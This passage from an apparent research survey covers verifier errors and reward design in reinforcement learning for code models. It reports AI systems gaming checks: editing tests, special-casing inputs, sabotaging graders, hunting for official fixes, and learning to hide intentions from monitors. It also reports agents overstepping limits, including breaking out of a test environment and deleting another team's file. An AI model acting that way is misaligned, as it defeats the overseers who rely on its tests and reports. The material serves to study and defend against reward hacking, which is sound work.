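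| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. A policy can adapt this way only if the verifier accepts some alternative and the policy finds it. If a verifier rejects every answer in some domain, the policy gets no useful signal there. A coding test that requires an unstated function name could have the same effect if the policy never produces that name.

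Systematic false positives were far more damaging. When the verifier accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so nearly every answer earned the full reward and learning stalled. When the word "Certainly" triggered the false positives, the policy mostly put it in front of sound reasoning. When the trigger was "python", the policy wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output, which was usually wrong.

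Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under a perfect verifier. Suppose one answer in a group of four is correct. Its true advantage is 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.58. If "Certainly" appears in the correct answer and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58)/2, or about 0.58, so rewarding it partly rewards correct answers. If "python" appears only in two wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58, and rewarding it teaches a habit that leads to wrong answers.

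The trigger also has to appear often enough for training to reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues tested about 60 short phrases as triggers, with one run for each. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14 and −0.13. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of the original model's answers but disappeared during training, and the final true reward was 0.89. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8%, and in that run the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering, and its true reward fell to 0.02.

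The verifier's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the policy trained with it ended up worse. The experiments show what systematic errors can do to training, but the errors had artificial triggers, most of which applied equally to every task.

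### Training on a real test suite that leaks

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in a widely used set of coding tests. Zhang preregistered the main experiment, fixing the main questions and the criteria for answering them before collecting the results.

Zhang trained two sets of policies on the same 250 MBPP tasks. One set earned its reward from MBPP's original tests, and the other from the far more numerous extra tests in MBPP+. Everything else was the same. Each set came from five 400-step GRPO runs starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. Zhang then graded all the policies with extra tests on 292 tasks not used in training, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+.

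The policies trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on the new tasks. The 90% interval runs from 0.42 points lower to 0.74 points higher, so the experiment ruled out a loss of 1.5 points, the limit Zhang had set in advance. On the training tasks, however, the weaker tests gave 8.37 points more reward, so someone who watched only the training reward would have thought the policies trained with them were much better.

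The small gap offers limited reassurance because training improved scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+. The results are consistent with a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of the overall gain.

Zhang counted a rewarded program as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 15% of rewarded programs met this definition. Because the extra tests also contain mistakes, Zhang audited all 2,821 of these programs and estimated that 47.57% were wrong, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. The others failed because of faulty extra tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or resource limits. The audit was exploratory, and its estimate fell from 68.84% as Zhang corrected the rules for classifying programs.

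Before training, a check that took little compute had shown which tasks would produce these programs. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. The ranking of tasks by this share closely matched their ranking by the share of disputed rewards during training, with a correlation of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. On the tasks the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

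Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the early check and training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra disputed rewards on flagged tasks, in percentage points | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Disputed programs that were truly wrong | 48% | 45% | 63% |

The policies did not appear to learn to exploit the leaks. In the main experiment, the disputed share of rewarded programs was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained models were already making the same mistakes. On the task that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on one trick. The problem did not grow in new 800-step runs with the other two models, although the Llama runs could not rule out a rise of several points.

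These results apply to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short tasks, and runs of 400 steps (800 in the follow-up). A larger model might find leaks that these models could not, and longer tasks might have more leaks.

### Why the studies disagree

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. The rate mainly determines how much the errors harm training when they are of the same type. Accounting for this resolves most of the apparent contradictions between the studies.

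*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, by Plesner and colleagues, and *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reach nearly opposite conclusions. The wrong reference answers in the second paper were ones the model already tended to give, so the reward reinforced those mistakes. Across five mathematics benchmarks, scores fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

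The training setup explains other differences. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from purely random errors, but they trained for a fixed amount, with a KL penalty and no cap on the size of individual updates. In a short test, restoring the cap raised the accuracy of a noisy run by about 6 points.

The effect of reward errors also depends on the model. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B solved 72.02% of problems on a mathematics benchmark after training with 40% of the questions' rewards flipped, compared with 75.85% after clean training. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although *J* was still 0.4. In another, completely random rewards improved a Qwen mathematics model by 21.4 points, even though *J* was 0. Researchers still dispute the cause. The model may have seen the benchmark's problems before, or the training algorithm may have amplified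 skills the model already had.

These results may not generalize, because 44 of the survey's 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics tasks. No training study has yet examined verifier errors for agents that work on whole software projects.

Zhang's and Egashira's results differ mainly in whether the policy could exploit the errors. Writing "python" earned a reward on every arithmetic problem, so a policy that learned to do so on one problem could do it on all the others. A gap in one MBPP test suite rewards a particular mistake on one task, so the policy has less to generalise. A habit that works on many tasks, such as writing code that recognises the tests, would be more like the "python" case.

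### What corrections can fix

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) showed that the rewards seen during training are generally not enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts, or to guarantee a reduction in them without losing correct answers. For example, if the hotel test accepts both AND and OR, the rewards are the same whichever one the task requires. The paper's correction relies on audits for extra information about correctness. It makes accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely, provided it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's push toward those errors.

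For random errors, an audit only has to estimate *a* and *b*. The simplest correction reverses the formula for the expected reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

With *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.05, an accepted program gets a reward of 1.0625 and a rejected one gets −0.1875. The average reward is then 0.95 × 1.0625 − 0.05 × 0.1875 = 1 for a correct program and 0.15 × 1.0625 − 0.85 × 0.1875 = 0 for a wrong one. Both averages are right, but individual rewards are still noisy, and the noise grows as *J* approaches 0. At *J* = 0.1, the correction multiplies every difference between rewards by ten, including differences caused by the check's mistakes.

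A correction of this kind also has to be applied after GRPO normalises the rewards. Gupta and Joshi point out that subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise cancel it. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled examples and corrected for them during training. This improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics, but by at most 1.5 points on code.

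The formula can't repair a systematic error. If the hotel test accepts every query, the correction gives AND and OR the same value, 1.0625. A related correction failed even with the true error rates when the wrong reference answers matched the model's own mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

False negatives are easier to reduce because only the rejected answers need a second check. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, a system for mathematics in which a small model rechecks answers that a fixed rule rejects. It improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. The second check can introduce false positives, and TinyV's developers did not report how many it introduced.

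Occasionally using a more reliable verifier can limit the damage from false positives. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct verifier on one step in ten, runs that had previously plateaued mostly recovered. They had to use it on every other step to prevent the collapse caused by the trigger "python". In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

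A builder who uses a test suite can also fix its errors directly. In Zhang's main experiment, 18 of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of the disputed rewards. Repairing those tasks first would remove much of the problem, although for some of them, the extra tests are what need repair.

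## Guarding a check against being gamed

Repairing weak tests helps when a policy's incorrect programs pass by accident. But a policy can also learn to write programs that fit the tests rather than the task, or to interfere with the tests themselves. Both are forms of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task.

Suppose the hotel's test database returns the same rooms for AND and OR. One policy misreads the task, writes AND instead of OR, and passes. Another writes a program that detects the test database and returns a stored copy of the expected list. Both programs are false positives, but only the second depends on the test, since a different test database would have led the policy to store a different list.

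An honest mistake and a habit of storing answers need different repairs. A new test that distinguishes AND from OR stops the honest mistake from earning a reward, but a policy that can see the new test can store its answer too. The habit can also spread across tasks, as "python" did in the arithmetic experiments. The policy doesn't have to intend to cheat, since training reinforces whatever earns the reward.

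### Three kinds of gaming

| Kind of gaming | What the program or agent does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Special-casing the tested inputs | Recognises the tests and returns the answers they expect | New inputs, on which the program fails |
| Interfering with the grading | Changes the tests, the timer or other software the grader uses | Grading the same work in a clean environment, where the score drops |
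| Finding the answer | Obtains an existing solution instead of working one out | A record of the agent's actions |

A program that passes every visible test but fails most new ones may be special-casing the visible tests, and its code may contain the stored answers. Failing some new tests does not prove special-casing, because a general solution with a rare bug can fail some too.

A model can interfere with any part of the grading. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on KernelBench, which rewards programs for running faster than a reference program on a graphics processor. The attacking model slowed down the reference program, so the grader reported a 93,862-fold speed-up.

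When an agent finds an answer instead of working it out, the answer can be entirely correct, so no test of the finished program will expose what the agent did. Rewarding this is still a poor idea, because a new bug has no official fix to find. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports training runs in which models retrieved fixes from leftover project history or copied missing code from another folder. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

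### Tests that no honest program can pass

It is hard to measure cheating when a passing program might be honest. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making the tests contradict the task. They took hard problems from LiveCodeBench and tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests in two ways:

- In the one-off version, a single test expects the wrong result, such as 5 where the task requires 4.
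- In the conflicting version, the suite contains both tests, so the same call would have to return 4 and 5.

The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. The researchers instructed them to follow the task description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the two conflicted. For the software tasks, the researchers kept only altered tests that both the original fix and an empty patch failed. The finished benchmark has 349 software tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench problems, each in both versions.

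GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off software tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. On the conflicting software tasks, editing the tests made up at least 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. One GPT-5 program returned an object that counted as equal to any text. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also cheated without editing the tests, in one case by writing a program that counted how often a test had called it and changed its answer on the second call.

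The conflicting tasks give stronger evidence, because a program can pass two contradictory tests only by gaming them. A one-off change may not contradict the task, since audits of SWE-bench Verified found that many issues leave details open. If the changed test covers one of those details, a model that passes it may not be violating the issue.

### Looking for an answer that isn't there

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) studied what models do when the answer cannot leak. Eight models and a baseline, Claude Opus 4.8, each made three attempts at 20 tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui blocked the network, removed all later versions of the code from each project's history, and gave the models read-only access to files.

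Nearly every model searched for the official fix anyway. The searches typically began after an honest attempt stalled. They started with the project's history, moved to its internal storage, and finally spread to the rest of the computer. One model reasoned that benchmarks often copy a whole project and reset it to an earlier version, so the fix might still be there. In another run, the model remembered that a fix existed, failed to download it, then worked one out by analysing the code. No model searched on two of the easiest tasks, correcting an email address and adding a file-type label. The baseline had only one flagged action, which Gui considered ordinary work for that task.

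Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, and the *Maco-RL* runs show that such leaks occur, but Gui compared finished models without varying their training. Some of the flagged actions, such as listing installed software, can also be normal engineering. The study included no GPT models.

Gui found more attempts to cheat on harder tasks, whereas ImpossibleBench, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, found more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easy. Gui counted attempts, which become more likely when honest work fails. ImpossibleBench counted only successful cheats, and in a large project even cheating may require the model to understand the code.

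### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Cheating that a model learns in one environment can appear in others. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in coding environments that rewarded hacking. Its cheating rate on the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench, which it was not trained on, rose from 3% to 38%, but its rate on the software tasks rose only slightly.

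They also tried to protect the model in advance by teaching copies of it, before the same training, a written constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. These copies still learned to cheat on ImpossibleBench, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution did not reduce the cheating. However, they still cheated less than the original model given the same training on School of Reward Hacks, a set of short writing and other text tasks unlike the training environments.

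Other research has found effects beyond cheating on tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini cite a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues in which models trained in simple environments with loopholes went on to exploit more complex ones, and sometimes altered their own reward function and hid the change. According to InternetUA, Anthropic researchers reported in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. Khursheed and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding that training a model on documents that describe reward hacking as acceptable does not stop misbehaviour from spreading once the model learns to hack.

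One possible reason is that the model learns to pursue whatever it believes the grader rewards. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI tested this with two copies of a model, according to a Chinese news article, 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026). They trained one copy on documents stating that the company's leaders valued honesty but the grader rewarded finished tasks, and the other on documents stating the reverse. In a coding test, each copy promised a supervisor not to edit a certain file, then got a task that required editing it. A version of o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The gap is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader outweighed beliefs about what the company's leaders valued, at least for this model in this test.

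### How often the newest models cheat

The most recent comparison comes from the AI safety company Gray Swan, which launched a public tracker in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Faisal and InternetUA give these results:

| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
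|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) asks whether this is the end of reward hacking. The rates above cannot show this, because they compare different companies' models at one time, not successive models from one company. They are also not comparable with GPT-5's 54% on ImpossibleBench, where cheating is the only way to pass. The scenarios also cover more than code. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a file that another team was using.

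Results from earlier in the year are less encouraging. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). OpenAI states in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as getting around controls. That finding covers browsing and office work, so it does not show how often the model cheats on code.

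### Clear instructions and limited access

On ImpossibleBench, small changes to the instructions had large effects. A loose prompt told the model to implement the specification and not to modify the tests. The strictest prompt also told the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini also gave models a way to end the task by asking for human help.

| Change | Conflicting tasks | GPT-5 cheating rate | o3 cheating rate |
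|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt instead of a loose one | LiveCodeBench | 92% to 1% | Over 85% to 33% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | SWE-bench | 66% to 54% | Not given |
| Option to ask for human help | SWE-bench | 54% to 9% | 49% to 12% |

The option to ask for help worked much less well with Claude Opus 4.1. These measurements also come from finished models. During training, cheating on a faulty test earns the reward and stopping to report it earns nothing, so repeated updates would work against the instruction. A builder who wants the model to report faulty tests would have to reward it for reporting them.

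Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored their performance on the original tasks and stopped them from editing tests, but didn't stop special-casing. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average share of original tasks solved from 80% to 83%, but also raised the average cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

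Hiding tests from the policy is therefore a good defence against special-casing, but it doesn't stop the policy from finding the answer. The models in Gui's study could not see the tests, and some of them searched the computer for a copy.

### Isolating and repairing the grader

To prevent interference, a builder can run the grader where the agent cannot reach it. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, combined such isolation with repeated attack and repair:

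1. The agent works in one sandbox. The system copies only its output files to a second sandbox and grades them there.
2. An attacking model reads the grader's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task.
3. If it succeeds, a repairing model changes the grader or shortens the list of files that the system copies.
4. The system keeps the repair only if a review finds that the task has not changed, earlier honest solutions still pass, and a new honest attempt succeeds.
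5. The attacker tries again on the repaired grader, for up to 15 rounds.

They used the relatively weak GPT-5.6-Luna to harden 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of work on the command line. Stronger models then attacked the result. These are the success rates for Claude Opus 5:

| Grader | Honest attempts | Attacks without the grader's code | Attacks guided by published exploits | Attacks with the grader's code |
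|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Isolated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 15 rounds of repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Isolation provided most of the protection against attackers who couldn't read the grader's code. It barely affected those who could, because the files copied into the second sandbox can still make the grader accept incorrect work. In one task, the system at first copied the agent's whole project folder, including tests the agent had replaced. The repairing model then limited the transfer to the one file the task required changing. The attacker next found a weakness in a library the grader used, and it found others after that one was repaired. When Zeng and colleagues collected attacks first and made a single repair, attackers with the grader's code still succeeded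 83.3% of the time.

A policy in training usually can't read the grader, but it gets far more attempts than these attackers did and learns from each reward. Its success rate could therefore exceed 12.1%. Zeng and colleagues did not train a policy with the hardened graders, leaving that to future work.

The checks on each repair prevent false negatives, where the grader rejects honest solutions. Without them, attacks with the grader's code succeeded less often (57.5%), but the share of honest attempts that passed fell to 71.2%. An earlier version of the method by Zhong, Segal and colleagues had more trouble with false negatives. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, it cut the success rate of attacks by a stronger model from 39% to 17%, but honest success also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. On KernelBench, it cut the attack success rate from 76% to 0%, but the final grader also rejected every honest solution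 because the repairs had blocked the standard method of submitting a program. The loop had not detected this because it checked repairs only against the reference solution, which never used that method. After a model relaxed two of the defences, 98% of honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro passed, and the attacks still failed.

Many of these repairs are reusable. All KernelBench tasks use the same grading software, and the final grader for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from the first task itself. Zhong, Segal and colleagues note that the repairs don't carry over to unrelated kinds of grading. Some tasks can't be repaired. One requires an agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the sandbox the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

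Isolation also does not prevent the third kind of gaming, because an agent can copy an existing fix without tampering with the grader. The *Maco-RL* team removed the project history that exposed fixes, along with build files and spare copies of the code. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes a similar cleanup, adds the tests only after the agent has finished, and replays the agent's work in a new sandbox. An agent could still find the fix on the internet, so the researchers also inspect the record of its actions and give confirmed cases a score of zero.

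### Monitoring how the policy works

Reading every record by hand would take too long, so researchers use language models as monitors. ImpossibleBench is a good test of these monitors because the cheating is known. Claude monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems. On the longer software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one case that Opus 4 missed, the cheating model gave a reasonable-sounding explanation, that its change kept older code working, but the change did the opposite of what the task asked.

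Monitors may also weaken as training proceeds. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiments, they caught fewer of the constitution-trained models' hacks than of the original model's. The same paper cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning catches far more reward hacking than one that sees only its actions. But when they used the monitor's verdict in training, the model learned to hide its intentions. It is therefore safer to use a monitor to find environments that need repair than to make it part of the reward.

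Another approach is to constrain the reasoning itself. Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, give the example of a small model that calculated 4.76%, which was wrong, and then rounded it to the expected answer of 5%. Their method compares the small model's text with a larger "teacher" model. Each token costs −log *μ*, where *μ* is the probability the teacher gives it, so unlikely tokens cost more. The text must satisfy

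max over *T* of (*C*₁ + … + *C*_*T*)/*T* ≤ *d*

which means that the average cost may not exceed *d* at any point. Let *d* be 0.5, and let every token in a ten-token answer cost 0.1 except the third, which costs 2. The average for the whole answer is only 0.29, but after three tokens it is 0.73, so the answer breaks the limit and gets a penalty. If the expensive token came last, the average would never exceed 0.29, and the answer would pass. The limit is thus much stricter early in an answer than late in it.

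In experiments on mathematics and code, the method matched ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers and broke the limit far less often, which was the aim of the training. An unlikely step can still be valid, so a policy that solves a problem in an unusual way may lose its reward.

### Whether a detector of gaming can be general

A single reward-hack detector that worked on all tasks would save builders a lot of work. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests how close language models come to being one. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 records of coding sessions, of which 249 are honest and the rest cover 54 types of reward hack. For example, the agent may copy the true labels into a model's predictions, or extend a time limit instead of making the program faster. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions,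 and three software engineers reviewed them.

The best detector, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for hacks and one for honest sessions. The F1 score for hacks combines the share of flagged sessions that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged. Random guessing would score about 50% on an evenly split set. The mix of sessions varied in the comparisons, so 50% is only a rough baseline, but neither score is good enough for a reward. Newer models may do better.

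Comparing attempts would suit GRPO, which already samples several programs for each task. However, Deshpande and colleagues found that detection improved when more of the group was honest. If a hack spread through the policy during training, each group would contain fewer honest attempts to compare it with, so the detector would probably get worse when it was most needed.

The models had the most difficulty with hacks that depend on the meaning of the task rather than the form of the code. A general checker can't judge correctness for the same reason. For example, a table of 12 stored answers is legitimate if the task is to convert month names to numbers, but a table of the test queries is a hack if the task is to rewrite any search query.

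How general a detector can be depends on the kind of gaming. A fixed rule can check whether the test files have changed, whatever the task. Detecting code that special-cases the test inputs requires new inputs with known answers for each task. Detecting a copied answer requires specifying which sources were off limits, since reading a project's history is often a normal part of fixing a bug.

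## Combining several checks into one reward

GRPO uses one number as the reward for each program, but a developer may have several checks, such as tests for correctness, an analyser for injection vulnerabilities and another for type annotations. The formula that combines their scores determines which faults a program can offset with good scores on other checks.

### REAL's weighted sum

Yao and colleagues add two scores in REAL. The detector's score *q* is 1 if it finds no fault and 0 otherwise. The functional score *f* is the share of unit tests that the program passes. The reward is

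*r* = *αq* + (1 − *α*)*f*

where *α* sets the balance between the two. REAL averages the scores, so *α* is 0.5. A program that does not run gets −1 instead.

The detector's verdict cannot be the only reward. In early experiments that used it alone, the policy learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments, which left a general checker nothing to flag.

Yao and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on SafeSQL, their database tasks, with each score alone and with both:

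| Reward | Functional | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Detector only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Tests and detector | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

Training on tests alone removed nearly all the security the model started with. Functional tests do not detect pasted input, so nothing in the reward discouraged it. The loss was smaller on SecCodePLT+, where the same kind of training lowered the share of secure code from 39.0% to 34.8%.

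With the detector alone, the model remained about as functional as before. On algorithm problems checked with MyPy, a half-billion-parameter model's functional rate fell from 19.7% to 4.4%, even though 99.8% of its programs passed MyPy.

### Sum, product and gate

A product reward multiplies the two scores, and a gated reward is 1 only if every check passes. The table compares both rewards with an equally weighted sum for a task with ten tests.

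| Program | Tests passed | Detector score | Sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but injectable | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe but empty | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe and partly correct | 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Safe and correct | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum gives an empty file half the reward. Lowering the detector's weight to 0.3 would reduce the empty file's reward to 0.3 but raise the injectable program's to 0.7. The product gives both a reward of zero and still rewards safe code for partial progress, while the gate rewards only the finished result.

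Under GRPO, the sum and the product can have the same effect. If these four programs form a group, both formulas give them advantages of −0.94, −0.94, 0.47 and 1.41. This is because each sum is 0.5 plus half the product, and GRPO's normalisation removes both the added constant and the scaling.

The sum and the product have different effects when some programs fail both checks. Suppose three attempts are injectable and fail every test, and the fourth is an empty file. The sum gives the empty file 0.5 for not being injectable and gives the others 0. The empty file's advantage is then 1.73, the same as a perfect program would get in its place. A policy could therefore learn to produce empty files even though the reward includes tests. The product gives all four programs 0, which leaves the policy unchanged.

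But multiplying the scores gives no training signal when every attempt is vulnerable to injection, even if some attempts pass all the tests and others pass none. Adding the scores would still reward the attempts that pass more tests.

The gate, which rewards only programs that pass every check, is the method that most often gives no learning signal. If 20% of a policy's programs pass the tests and 20% pass the detector, independently, only 4% pass both. A group of eight then contains no success 72% of the time, compared with 17% for the tests alone. One remedy is to sample more programs. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, start with four programs per task and add up to four more until the rewards differ.

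False negatives also accumulate in a gate. Semgrep accepted about 68% of the safe programs in Firouzi and Ghafari's study. If it were combined with tests that accept 95% of correct programs, and the errors were independent, the gate would accept only about 65% of the programs that are both safe and correct. A false alarm removes half of a program's reward under the equally weighted sum and all of it under the product or gate, so the product and gate need analyser rules that rarely flag safe code.

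### Share of tests passed or all-or-nothing

The functional score can be the share of tests passed, as in REAL, or it can be 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Partial credit leaves fewer groups in which all rewards are equal, and such groups provide no training signal. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with up to four attempts at each problem, and 60% to 70% of groups had equal rewards under the all-or-nothing reward.

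However, more signal does not reliably produce a better policy. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with each reward, keeping everything else the same. They used GRPO and RLOO, a related method that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the share of new problems solved, averaged over two benchmarks.

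| Model and method | One attempt, all-or-nothing | One attempt, share passed | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing | 16 attempts, share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

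Partial credit sped up early learning in the first of these runs, but this advantage faded. With 16 attempts, the all-or-nothing policies did better than the partial-credit policies in every pair.

A program that passes more tests is not always closer to being correct. In one task, a program had to compute, for each number in a grid, the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12345. One attempt multiplied everything together and then divided, and it passed 84% of the tests before the huge numbers made it time out. Another attempt was closer to a correct solution but scored lower because of a bug, so GRPO favoured the first attempt even though its approach would not lead to a correct solution.

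Li and colleagues had a model compare wrong programs with a correct solution on 392 tasks where no attempt had fully passed. In 57% of these tasks, the reward encouraged a program with an unpromising approach and discouraged one that needed only a small repair.

When the reward is the share of tests passed, easy tests can give wrong code a high score. On 53% of the problems in the TACO dataset, Qwen3-8B already passed more than 90% of the tests at least 80% of the time. If a hotel search query confuses AND with OR but still returns the right rooms in eight of ten test databases, it scores 0.8.

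Wang and colleagues correct for this in their method, VeRPO, by dividing each test's weight by roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate. The eight easy hotel tests would then count as much together as the two hard ones, and the AND query would score 0.5. VeRPO also gives extra weight to hard tests and adds a separate reward for passing the whole suite. These are the shares of Codeforces problems solved when the model could make several attempts:

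| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 31.6% |
| Share of tests passed | 29.4% |
| VeRPO's weighted tests alone | 37.6% |
| Extra weight for hard tests without the correction, plus the full-pass reward | 35.1% |
| Full VeRPO | 40.4% |

With a single attempt, VeRPO beat the all-or-nothing reward by an average of only 1.3 percentage points across six benchmarks. Li and colleagues also tried weighting tests by difficulty without VeRPO's correction or its full-pass reward, and found no reliable gain.

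A simpler compromise is to start with partial credit and switch to all-or-nothing later. When Li and colleagues switched after 256 of 768 updates, the policy solved 40.6% of problems with one attempt and 57.8% with 16. These results were almost identical to those from using the all-or-nothing reward throughout, so the warm-up did no lasting harm but had no clear benefit.

### Why weights can fail

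Suppose a reward gives 0.9 for safe, correct code and a bonus of 0.1 for type annotations. In a group of eight programs, seven earn 1 and the last, which lacks only the annotations, earns 0.9. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the last program's advantage is −2.65, the same as a completely wrong program would receive among seven perfect ones. When programs tie on everything else, even a tiny bonus therefore affects their advantages as much as a large one would.

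In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a related loss of information. With two yes-or-no rewards and two answers in a group, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, even though the better answer meets only one requirement in the first case and both in the second. Their method normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. Removing the division by the standard deviation did not solve the problem alone. In their experiments on calling software tools, a policy trained that way never learned the required output format.

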